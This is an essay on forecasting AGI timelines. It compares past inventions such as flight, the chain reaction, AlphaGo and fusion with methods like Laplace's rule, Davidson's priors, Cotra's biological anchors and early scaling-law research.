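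The report in *The Times* annoyed Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently left Nazi Germany for London. While waiting to cross a street, he thought of using neutrons, which have no electric charge and so can reach a nucleus without being repelled. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each split could cause two more. After 80 doublings, the reaction would reach about 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the idea to 12 September, the day the report appeared, while the BBC's *A Point of View* puts it in early October. On either date, Szilard had found the outline of a path within weeks of Rutherford's speech.

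Szilard did not know which element would work. *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968) describes how he looked for one for years and then gave up. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent because he could not make the process work. That same month, Otto Hahn found in Berlin that uranium splits in two when it absorbs a neutron. Szilard heard the news in January and saw at once that the fragments ought to give off neutrons, so he cancelled his letter. Enrico Fermi had probably split uranium in Rome as early as 1934 without recognising it.

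The account of Fermi's doubts also comes from Szilard's memoir, so it relies on Szilard's recollection of what Fermi said. In early 1939 Szilard asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to tell Fermi that a chain reaction in uranium might be possible and that they should keep it secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, he said there was only a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, by which he meant 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

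Yudkowsky retold this as 90% confidence that a chain reaction was impossible, which makes Fermi sound more dogmatic than he does in the memoir. Yudkowsky also wrote that Fermi said a year later that useful nuclear power was fifty years off, but admitted that he had lost the reference. Fermi is a poor example of an expert who saw no path. He gave the chain reaction low odds, but according to Szilard, he had thought of it independently and had already discussed it at a meeting in Washington.

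Fermi's doubts did not last long. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn used it to detect the neutrons they had hoped fission would release. Fermi found them in a separate experiment. Their first design put uranium in water, but water absorbs too many neutrons, and in July Szilard's calculations suggested graphite instead. Fermi's team achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago on 2 December 1942, nine years after Szilard had the idea and four years after the discovery of fission.

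Even after the path to a nuclear bomb had become visible, most physicists misjudged how far off it was. Badash and colleagues found that the nuclear physicists of 1939 thought the applications too remote to examine carefully, and assumed that if anyone made a weapon, it would be the next generation. The first bomb exploded in July 1945.

### Go

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player typically has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess. The chess programs of the 1990s looked many moves ahead and scored the positions they reached, but nobody could write a good rule for scoring a Go position. In July 1997, two months after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, the distinguished astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. Hut was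 a keen Go player but not a professional Go programmer.

Part of the path to strong computer Go appeared in 2006, when Rémi Coulom and others began writing programs that judged a position by playing many partly random games from it to the end and counting the wins. These programs improved steadily, and by 2013 the best could beat a professional who gave them a head start of four stones. Even so, when *Wired* asked Coulom in 2014 how long a computer would need to win without a head start, he guessed ten years and added that he didn't like making predictions. That year, researchers showed that deep networks could learn to predict the moves of strong players. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined such networks with Coulom's kind of search, and also improved by playing against itself. It beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016.

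Hut was wrong by about eighty years. Coulom's error may be more instructive, because he had helped develop the research path and was measuring his progress along it, yet he still expected success to take five times as long as it did. But Go is a single game with fixed rules and a clear winner, and AlphaGo was narrow AI, so the case is good evidence about how experts forecast AI research but weaker evidence about how long a general system would take.

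### Fusion power

People knew the path to fusion energy early and still had to wait. In 1920 the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington suggested that stars keep hot by fusing hydrogen into helium. Four hydrogen atoms, each weighing 1.008, make one helium atom weighing 4, and the missing 0.8% of the mass becomes energy. Two years later the chemist Francis Aston calculated that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive the ocean liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back at full speed. He thought that releasing this energy might be humanity's greatest achievement. Badash and colleagues quote both men.

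Fusion researchers needed a way to hold fuel at around a hundred million degrees long enough to get back more energy than it takes to heat it. By the mid-1950s physicists had several designs that used magnetic fields, and the British engineer John Lawson had worked out how hot and dense the fuel must be and for how long. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that somebody would find a method of controlled fusion within twenty years. Researchers had a list of what they needed, and governments paid for large machines. Ng and LeCun had no such list for AGI.

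In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel pellet and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy out. The lasers used about 300 megajoules of electricity. No power station yet runs on fusion, about seventy years after Bhabha's forecast.

Fusion had a known path, so it does not directly support the inference from "no known path" to "far off". It does show that a technology can be very slow to arrive even when scientists understand the physics and have plenty of time and money. Brooks gave the smaller example of GPS. Its first satellites went up in 1978, but the US armed forces repeatedly came close to cancelling it and did not generally accept that it was useful until the early 2000s. AGI could likewise be far off despite a known path if it needed machines that each took fifteen years to build.

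### Transmutation, gravity and the circle

Alchemists tried for centuries to turn one metal into another without a workable path, and as chemists learned what elements are, they became increasingly sure that nobody would ever find one. *Nature*'s 1933 report says the problem survived because the physicist Michael Faraday had stated it clearly in the nineteenth century. Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896, and within a few years Rutherford and his colleague Frederick Soddy argued that radioactive elements change into other elements by themselves. Lord Kelvin, then the most eminent physicist in Britain, was ready to accept this for radium in 1904 but found the evidence unsatisfactory in 1907. When a colleague suggested that he read the evidence, he replied that he had read Rutherford's book and remained unconvinced.

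People searched for centuries for a way to change one element into another. By 1911 Rutherford had worked out that an atom has a small, heavy nucleus, and physicists soon realised that they would have to alter the nucleus to change an element permanently. Eight years later, in 1919, Rutherford announced that he had done it by firing helium nuclei at nitrogen. When a nitrogen nucleus absorbed a helium nucleus, it threw out a proton and became a form of oxygen.

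Someone in 1850 who said transmutation was at least several decades away because nobody knew how to begin would have been right. Newcomb's rule fits this case much better than it fits flight, because chemists were missing an agency they had no conception of. It also fits the chain reaction, which depended on the neutron. But the rule doesn't predict when the new agency will be discovered, and James Chadwick discovered the neutron only ten years before the Chicago pile worked.

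Other problems that experts saw no way to solve remain unsolved. In the essay on flying machines, Newcomb hoped that physicists would discover the cause of gravity and perhaps learn to evade it. He did not know how to evade gravity or build a flying machine, but he thought research on gravity was more promising than "mere ingenious contrivances" of the kind the Wrights were then assembling. The Wrights flew eight weeks later, but after more than a century nobody can control gravity or knows a path to doing so.

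He also wondered whether flight might be like squaring the circle, a problem from ancient Greece that asks for a square with exactly the same area as a given circle, drawn using only an unmarked ruler and compasses. Mathematicians tried for some two thousand years. Those tools can produce only lengths obtained from whole numbers by arithmetic and repeated square roots, and every such length is the solution of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π is not the solution of any such equation, so the side of the required square cannot be constructed. Any search that fails for long enough may be failing because no path exists, but that explanation is hard to apply to AGI, because the human brain already does what AGI would have to do.

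### The lead times side by side

The table treats a path as visible from the date when at least one person working on the problem had a workable outline of the solution, even if most of their colleagues did not know about it. Where that date is debatable, the table lists two dates.

| Invention or problem | Doubt or forecast | Path visible | Done | From the doubt to the result | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
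| Powered flight | Wright, 1901 (recalled in 1908) | 1902 | 1903 | 2 years | About 1 year |
| Powered flight | Newcomb, October 1903 | 1902 | 1903 | 8 weeks | About 1 year |
| Nuclear chain reaction | Rutherford, 1933 | 1933 or 1938 | 1942 | 9 years | 9 or 4 years |
| Computer that beats top Go players | Hut, 1997 | 2006 or 2014 | 2016 | 19 years | 10 or 2 years |
| Deliberate transmutation | Chemists from the 17th century on | 1911 | 1919 | Up to two centuries or more | 8 years |
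| Fusion power | Bhabha, 1955 (expected it by 1975) | 1950s | Not yet | Still waiting | 70 years so far |
| Control of gravity | Newcomb, 1903 | Not yet | Not yet | Still waiting | Unknown |
| Squaring the circle | Ancient mathematicians found no method | Never | Proved impossible, 1882 | Never | None |

In every case where the invention was completed, the lead time was ten years or less. This is not strong evidence that lead times are usually short, because we can measure a lead time only after an invention is complete, so the comparison leaves out slow inventions still in progress. If fusion were completed tomorrow, its lead time would be the longest by far.

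The lead times also depend on what counts as a path, and a looser definition makes them longer. The chain reaction has a lead time of four years if Szilard had only a hope until Hahn's discovery, and flight has one of more than ten years if its path began with the gliders of the 1890s.

### How the stories get chosen

People remember experts who dismissed an invention just before it arrived. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* includes Wright's prediction that flight was fifty years away, Kelvin's 1895 denial that heavier-than-air flying machines were possible, and a 1903 *New York Times* editorial that estimated flight would take one million to ten million years. Magazines don't print lists of experts who correctly said a machine was remote, because such predictions are too common and too dull.

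Suppose experts see no way to make 1,000 inventions, and 20 of them arrive within ten years anyway. A writer could fill a book with those 20 mistakes and leave out the 980 cases where the experts were right. If 600 had arrived instead, the book would look much the same, so a reader who has only the book can't tell whether experts are wrong 2% of the time or 60%.

The same thing happens to a single expert's remarks. Rutherford's 1933 verdict on atomic energy, nine years before the Chicago pile, is famous, but hardly anyone quotes him saying in 1914, 28 years before the pile, that it did not look promising. He had much the same reasons both times, so a fair test of his judgement would count both verdicts and any others in between. The blunter versions of his "moonshine" remark have also circulated much more widely than the carefully qualified one.

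Some people who tell these stories are arguing a case. For example, *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* retells the exchange between Fermi and Rabi on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superintelligence. The exchange happened if Szilard remembered it correctly, but someone arguing for calm could cite fusion instead. The slow cases described above are also a selection, because failures that nobody wrote about left no record to check.

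Flight and the chain reaction therefore refute the claim that inventions without a known path are *always* decades away, but they can't show how often such inventions arrive sooner. Newcomb gave optimists about flight a similar warning, which was good advice even though they turned out to be right. He told them not to draw conclusions from past successes without considering "the conditions on which success has depended".

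### Which cases AI resembles

The human brain is a working example of general intelligence, as birds were of flight. Newcomb objected that a bird does not have to carry a 150-pound man, which was a reasonable caution against relying too heavily on the example. Stars are an equally good example of fusion, and people have known this since the 1920s, but no one has built a fusion power station. A working example makes it very unlikely that a problem is impossible, as squaring the circle is, but it is little help in predicting when the problem will be solved.

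The number of people trying doesn't separate the quick cases from the slow ones either. Introducing Wright's talk *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901) to a society of engineers in Chicago, Chanute said that until recently engineers had "fought shy" of flight. The field was still small when the Wrights solved the problem, whereas fusion has had thousands of researchers in many countries. A crowded field does strengthen Yudkowsky's point that one expert's ignorance is weak evidence. Fermi, Szilard and a group in Paris under Frédéric Joliot were all looking for neutrons from fission within weeks of one another, so a physicist who was stuck in early 1939 could not assume that everyone else was. AI also had many capable groups by 2015.

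Resources seem to matter more. Szilard started with a borrowed $2,000, and the US Navy turned down his request for money, but within a few years the government was spending about $2 billion on the atomic bomb. DeepMind had the support of Google, which bought it in 2014. Funding for fusion grew quickly in the 1970s, then fell in the United States during the 1980s. Spending on AI was rising fast between 2015 and 2019, so AI looked more like the chain reaction after 1939 than like fusion.

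The time each attempt takes may matter as much as the total budget. The Wrights could test a wing shape in an afternoon, and DeepMind could have AlphaGo play a vast number of games without building anything. A new fusion machine takes years to design and build, so researchers learn from their mistakes slowly. AI research is mostly software, and in 2015 a team could train a typical network in days or weeks. In this respect it was much more like research on Go than research on fusion. However, the Wrights and DeepMind also had a clear measure of success, which researchers working towards AGI did not.

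In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Arthur C. Clarke distinguished two kinds of failed forecast, and his distinction applies to the sceptics' main point, that an essential idea was missing. A forecaster has a failure of nerve when all the relevant facts are available but he refuses to accept where they lead, and a failure of imagination when he does not allow for a decisive fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke used Newcomb as an example of the first and Rutherford of the second. Lee and LeCun could have been wrong about AI in either way. The methods of 2015 might already have been sufficient, or somebody might have found the missing idea the following year.

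They could also have been right, in which case the best comparison is with the alchemists. Soddy observed that radioactive change releases nearly a million times as much energy as anyone had previously obtained from the same weight of matter. Chemical reactions do not change the nucleus, so no furnace could have turned lead into gold, however large or well staffed it was. Rising budgets, many competing groups and quick experiments help people move along a path, but they would only have brought the alchemists to the limits of their furnaces sooner.

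## Forecasts that do not need a known path

In 2017 nobody could tell whether AI researchers were in the position of the alchemists or of the Wrights. A forecaster could still estimate AGI's arrival date from how long people had been trying, how long comparable problems had taken, or how much compute the job might require. These methods don't require a plan for building AGI, so their results show what someone who accepted the leaders' premise could reasonably have concluded.

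### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, works equally well for something that has never happened. Suppose each year of AI research has the same unknown chance, p, of producing AGI, and every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. Averaged over all those values, the chance that n years in a row fail is 1/(n + 1), and the chance that n + m years in a row fail is 1/(n + m + 1). So if n years have already failed, the chance of success within m more is:

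1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

Most people date the field from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which makes n = 61 in 2017. The rule gives AGI a 24% chance of arriving within 20 years (1 − 62/82) and a 62% chance within 100 (1 − 62/162). The chance reaches 50% in 2079, because the rule always gives about a 50% chance that a search will continue for at least as long as it already has.

These numbers are too high. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) points out that someone who applied the rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten. Even the field's founders were less optimistic. The forecast also depends on an arbitrary choice about how to divide up time. The chance of success within the first ten years rises to 99% if each month counts as an attempt, and falls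 to 83% if each attempt lasts two years.

The rule's estimates also depend only on whether AGI has arrived, not on what AI systems can do. It gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving between 2017 and 2026, so the lack of a system that everyone accepts as AGI is no surprise. Recalculating in 2026 lowers the chance for the next 20 years only from 24% to 22%, despite nine years of enormous change in AI.

### Davidson's repair

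Davidson kept Laplace's method but replaced its absurd starting point. Before counting any failures, the forecaster chooses a chance of success for the first year, based on how hard such projects usually are. If that chance is 1/N, the chance of success in the next year, after n failed years, is 1/(N + n). Laplace's rule is the special case where N is 2.

Davidson's preferred value for N was about 300, and he thought anything from 100 to 1,000 was reasonable. He based this on four reference classes, which are sets of past cases chosen for comparison:

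- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, with a median time to completion of 75 years. Allowing for the failures that such a list leaves out, he suggested a 25% chance of success within a century, which makes N about 300.
- Technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 and that would transform society. If there were ten of these and he expected fewer than one in twenty to arrive in a decade, N should be above 100.
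- Inventions that have transformed work and society. He counted two in all of history, and adjusting for the faster progress of modern times, he put N above 130.
- Notable mathematical conjectures, which suggest an N of about 170.

With N at 300, a forecaster in 2017 would have given AGI a 5% chance within 20 years and a 22% chance within 100.

Davidson then tried counting researchers' work and computing power instead of years. If progress depends on the number of researchers, a fast-growing field makes more attempts each year than a slow one. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, compared with about 4% for the effective number of researchers in the United States as a whole. Counting researchers' work raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. Counting increases in the compute behind the largest AI system raised it to about 15%. He averaged these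 approaches, allowed a 10% starting chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18% by 2036.

The calculation also shows that the field's past failures are only weak evidence that AGI is far off. The White House's council had treated decades of slow progress as a sign that AGI was remote, but if the yearly chance of success started at 1 in 300, 61 years of failure lower it only to 1 in 361. Six decades without success is not unusual for a project that people expect to take centuries. Davidson concluded that anyone who gives AGI less than about a 5% chance by 2036 must be relying mainly on a belief that it was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years. They may be right, but their confidence does not come mainly from the lack of success since 1956.

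LeCun might object that AGI requires many separate advances, and that a single yearly chance ignores this. Davidson tested versions in which researchers must complete several independent tasks. When he kept the chance of success in the first century the same, the chance by 2036 rose slightly, from 4.2% with one task to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. If AGI needs many advances, it was very unlikely to arrive in the 1960s, so more of the total chance falls in later decades. Putting the tasks in a fixed order, like LeCun's mountains, had a similar effect. However, these versions don't specify how many tasks remain, and perhaps only one does. Anyone with good reason to think that several remain, or that needing so many tasks makes success within a century less likely, should give a lower figure.

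### The starting year and the reference class

Forecasts from Laplace's rule depend heavily on the year when counting starts. Starting in 1956 gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. If every year since 5000 BC counts as a failed attempt, because people have been trying to save themselves work since farming began, the chance falls to about 0.2%. A forecaster could also start in 2000, around when computers comparable to the brain first became affordable, and ignore earlier failures because nobody then had adequate hardware. That raises the chance to 43%.

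The starting year matters much less in Davidson's version. Technology advanced very little each year in ancient times, so he weighted each year based on population, economic growth or technological progress. The seven thousand years before 1956 therefore count as 139 to 220 modern years. With N at 300, starting that early gives about a 3% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 4.2% for a start in 1956 and 4.8% for a start in 2000.

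The choice of reference class is a more serious problem. The estimate for 2036 is 12% if N is 50 and 0.5% if N is 3,000, and no fact about AGI shows which past projects it most resembles. Davidson called all four of his arguments for N "fairly weak" and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. But a forecaster who rejects all of his comparisons still has to choose a number, and that number will imply a view about how hard AGI is. The no-path argument has the same weakness in a worse form, because its reference class is inventions that experts saw no way to make, and nobody has measured how long those took.

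A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the report, objected more fundamentally that it made no sense to speak of a "first trial" for AGI at all, let alone to give it a probability that affects every later one. Research indeed doesn't consist of identical yearly attempts. Davidson replies that the attempts are only a convenient way to produce a spread of dates, and that a different method with comparable inputs would give much the same spread.

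Another commenter, on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, thought its estimates put AGI too late. The commenter reasoned that the number of people interested in the timing of AI keeps growing, so most of them will live shortly before AGI arrives, and anyone who asks when it will arrive should expect to be one of them. The same reasoning would have misled people who asked in 1970.

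### How long mathematicians take

Mathematical conjectures are a natural comparison for an invention without a known path. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians believe but have not proved, and nobody can be sure what a proof will require until somebody finds one. AI Impacts measured how long conjectures take to be resolved, as Bergal describes in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*. In 2014 its researchers collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates when mathematicians proposed and resolved them, and in 2020 they updated the list.

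Many of the conjectures were still open, and leaving them out would have made the typical wait look too short. The researchers used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medical statistics that handles patients who are still alive when a study ends. For each age, it calculates what share of the conjectures that had stayed open that long mathematicians resolved at that age. An open conjecture that is 40 years old counts as evidence only about the first 40 years.

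The share of conjectures still open fell along a smooth curve, halving every 117 years. This means mathematicians have about a 1 in 170 chance of resolving a given open conjecture in any year, an 11% chance over 20 years and a 45% chance over a century. On this curve, a conjecture open for 200 years is as likely to be resolved next year as a new one. If AGI were like this, 61 years of failure would give a forecaster no reason to change the estimate for the next 20 years.

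Bergal warns that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody eventually proved it, which makes the waits look too short, or if it was especially hard, which makes them look too long. The Wikipedia list is also not a random sample, and the latest part of the curve rests on few conjectures. Davidson thought the conjecture data was the best he had but the least relevant of his four classes, because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

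This half-life was measured when only people could find proofs, so it may already be out of date and is a poor guide to the next hundred years. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI models solved more than half of a set of problems called First Proof, with varying amounts of human help. Scientific American reports that models have also helped with the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Most of that help was finding overlooked results in the literature, but in at least two cases a model produced an original proof with little human input. These are a tiny share of the world's open problems, and many are less famous than the conjectures on Wikipedia.

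### Forecasts from compute

Other forecasters looked at hardware. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the human retina with computer programs that did similar work, then scaled up to the size of the whole brain. In 1998 he predicted that cheap computers would match the brain's power in the 2020s. Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder, also followed the growth of computing power closely. At the end of 2011, he gave 2028 as the average of his forecast for human-level AGI. At the end of 2017, that date was eleven years away, while many leaders of the field were saying that AGI was decades away.

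Such forecasts are weak because people could have a computer as powerful as a brain and still not know what program to run on it. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, tried to address this weakness in a 2020 draft report on what she called biological anchors. As she explained in a 2021 interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, earlier forecasts from brain power had mostly put AGI between 2010 and 2030 because forecasters underestimated how hard it would be to find the right program. Evolution found one without understanding anything, through trial and error over an enormous number of animals. Training a neural network is also a search, and a much more efficient one. Cotra therefore assumed that people who didn't know how to design intelligence could still produce it by paying for enough search.

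She was forecasting transformative AI, which she defined as AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times faster. Such AI could lack some abilities that AGI would have. Her reasoning had four steps.

First, she used her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate that the brain does about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. The brain has about 10¹⁵ connections between neurons, and each fires about once a second.

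Second, she guessed that a transformative model would need to be about ten times larger than this, because human designs are usually less efficient than evolved ones. A camera, for instance, is bulkier than an eye and captures less.

Third, she estimated how much compute training such a model would take with 2020 methods. She did this in six ways and gave each a weight. The table uses the figures in Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*.

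| Basis for the estimate | Typical number of operations | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A human brain growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| A network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| A brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
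| All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

The three brain-sized networks differ in how long the model must act before its trainers can tell whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while one that learns to play the strategy game *StarCraft* may have to finish a ten-minute match first. Longer tasks require more compute for each piece of feedback. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3, the largest training run at the time, had used about 3 × 10²³ operations. Her most heavily weighted estimate was a hundred billion times higher.

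Finally, Cotra estimated when somebody could afford this. She assumed that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the largest country's economy. She arrived at a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 (which she rounded to 2050), and about a 22% chance that it would come after 2100.

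A forecaster in 2017 could have done only part of this. The figures for evolution and a growing child required no new findings, but the ones for brain-sized networks relied on recent measurements of how the compute needed for training rises with network size. With only the first two figures, the forecaster would have had a range of thirteen orders of magnitude.

*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) moved the median ten years earlier, to about 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036. The main reason was that Cotra no longer required a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker does. She now thought automating most AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. Writing code also gives quick feedback, so training for it should cost less.

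### Whether compute can replace ideas

Lee and LeCun thought AGI needed new ideas, and more computation is not obviously a substitute for them. Cotra's answer was partly that evolution produced intelligence without having ideas, and partly that she expected people to have some. Her forecast includes them as algorithmic improvements that arrive at a steady rate, without specifying what they will be. Many ideas that nobody could have described in advance still arrive at a fairly regular pace, so the need for an unknown idea may not be the barrier that the no-path argument implies.

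This was also where her forecast went most wrong. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander cites John Crox's 2025 comparison of Epoch AI's data with a later model by Davidson that built on Cotra's. Cotra and Davidson had expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual improvement was about 200%. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because it would be a much broader target than one benchmark. Alexander thinks efficiency improves more slowly on an old, easy task than at the frontier. Cotra herself had said she spent the least time on this part of the forecast.

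Together with faster growth in compute, this meant that the effective resources behind the largest models grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's later model, the predicted date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. The new date agrees with what many forecasters believed in 2026, but this doesn't confirm the model, because they could all be wrong, and nobody will know until AGI arrives or fails to.

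Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach because he doubted that the compute used by brains or evolution is a good guide to how much a machine needs, and he expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant. According to Alexander, no such method had appeared by February 2026, and progress had mostly followed measurable trends. Yudkowsky also argued that AGI would come before 2050 either way, because researchers would look for better methods if existing ones were too slow. His doubts about knowing the path led him to expect AGI sooner than Cotra did.

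*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating how much compute AGI requires is the hard part, and that later forecasters kept Cotra's framework but discarded her biological estimates. The criticism is fair, since the simplest of those estimates has already turned out to be too low. A brain running at 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 10²⁴ operations in the thirty years it takes to mature. Epoch AI notes that Google used more than twice that to train its language model PaLM, which was not AGI. Cotra had expected this, so she raised the figure to 10²⁸ and gave it only 5% of the weight. Moravec may have been roughly right about when the hardware would arrive, but the hardware alone was not enough to produce AGI.

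The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now bases its compute requirement on the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the nonprofit METR. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group moved its forecasts slightly earlier again in August. An automated programmer is much less than AGI, but the group's dates make Legg's date of 2028 look less eccentric than it did in 2017. Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the software engineering forecasts she had made on 14 January already felt "much too conservative".

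Compute has also grown faster than Davidson assumed in the more cautious of his 2021 cases. In that case, the price of compute would fall a hundredfold by 2036 and the largest training run would cost $100 million, about 22 times what GPT-3 cost. Such a run would use about 2,200 times as much compute as GPT-3. If compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, as Alexander reports, companies reached that level by 2026. In Davidson's terms, they made sixteen years of attempts in six. Each further attempt is now slightly less likely to succeed, because so many have failed, but more of them will take place before 2036 than he allowed for.

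### What a forecaster could have said in 2017

The table applies the methods that ignore compute to 2017, counting from 1956.

| Method | AGI within 20 years | AGI within 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laplace's rule | 24% | 62% |
| Davidson's rule, first-year chance of 1 in 100 | 11% | 38% |
| Davidson's rule, first-year chance of 1 in 300 | 5% | 22% |
| Davidson's rule, first-year chance of 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 9% |
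| Rate for mathematical conjectures | 11% | 45% |

Every method here except Laplace's rule makes it more likely than not that AGI would take more than a century. So the leaders who expected a long wait had a reasonable case, and Holdren and Smith's "very unlikely" within 20 years is consistent with most of the table. But a 5% or 11% chance is far too large to justify saying that AGI is "at least decades" away and that nobody needs to prepare. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and his organisation used that estimate to decide where to spend money.

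Cotra said in *Forecasting Transformative AI* that people tended to fall into two camps. One thought computers were now as powerful as brains, so AGI could come any day. The other thought deep learning could not get there, so AGI was perhaps 70 years off. She thought most people knew too little to join either camp and should spread their probabilities more widely. Someone who doesn't know the path can't rule out the next decade or the next few centuries. To narrow that range, they need evidence about AI itself, which Davidson deliberately left out. He admitted this probably made his figures for the next few years too high, because the systems of 2020 were still far less capable than AGI.

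## How scaling became a path, and whether it leads all the way

Davidson did not include evidence of what AI systems could do in his calculation. Researchers had been collecting such evidence since at least 2017, when Brooks wrote that people had "no real idea yet" how to build AGI. By 2020 they had published a network design that computers could train quickly, measurements of how fast errors fall as networks and data grow, and a language model that did tasks nobody had trained it for. Hardly any of them claimed to be building AGI, but they now had a method that kept improving as people put more resources into it, which is one meaning of a known path.

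### The Transformer

Less than three months before Brooks's essay, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the network design behind almost every large language model since. The team, mostly at Google, wanted to improve machine translation.

The best translation systems of the time mostly used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra chips can do little to speed up reading a single sentence. Distance between words is also a problem, because if the meaning of the fortieth word depends on the second, the information has to survive 38 updates of the summary.

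A Transformer processes all the words in a passage together. For each word it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To work out what "it" means in a sentence about a trophy and a suitcase, the network compares the query for "it" with the key of every word, which gives each word a score. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, then averages the words' values using those weights. If "trophy" gets most of the weight, the new description of "it" will contain mostly information about the trophy. The comparison works the same way however far apart the words are, and chips can do all the comparisons at once because none depends on another's result.

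Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger network on about 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences, which took three and a half days on eight graphics chips. The network scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely machine translations match human ones. The previous record, about 26.4, came from a combination of several networks that had needed more than three times as much compute. The team also got good results using the design to analyse the grammar of English sentences.

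"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer in 2017, which let researchers spend far more compute on language without waiting months for a network to read its training text. The paper removed a practical obstacle but did not explain how to build AGI.

### What Baidu measured

Ng had run research at Baidu until March 2017. That December, a team at the company published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), which reported an experiment on how much a network improves when it has more data. The experiment took about 50 years of computing time, spread over many graphics chips. Better designs, the team wrote, "often depend on unreliable epiphany". But a company could buy more data and computing power, so it would help to know in advance how much improvement it would get for the money.

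They took leading networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. For each, they cut the training data into pieces, starting in some cases from a thousandth of the full set and roughly doubling each time. They searched for the network size that did best on each piece, then plotted its error against the amount of data.

In all four areas the errors followed a power law, which means multiplying the data by a fixed number always multiplies the error by another fixed number. The steepness varied a lot.

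| Task | Fitted exponent | Fall in error with ten times the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising images (first guess) | −0.309 | 51% |
| Recognising speech | −0.299 | 50% |
| Translating German into English | −0.128 | 26% |
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 14% |

Changing the network's design hardly affected the steepness of the line. Two quite different kinds of recurrent network had nearly identical exponents on next-word prediction, and a better design only moved the line down. Hestness and colleagues could not explain this. Existing theory mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, much steeper than most of those they measured.

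They expected each line to flatten eventually, because some errors can't be removed. If the labels in the data are wrong, for example, even a perfect network will seem to make mistakes. None of the lines for the real applications they tested had flattened yet. A reader in 2017 could therefore conclude that more resources would keep bringing improvement up to some unknown point, but not that the improvement would lead to general intelligence. Language was the least encouraging of the four areas, because its errors fell the most slowly.

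*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) describes the Baidu results as strikingly consistent, then predicts error from network size and the amount of data together.

### The people who bet on compute

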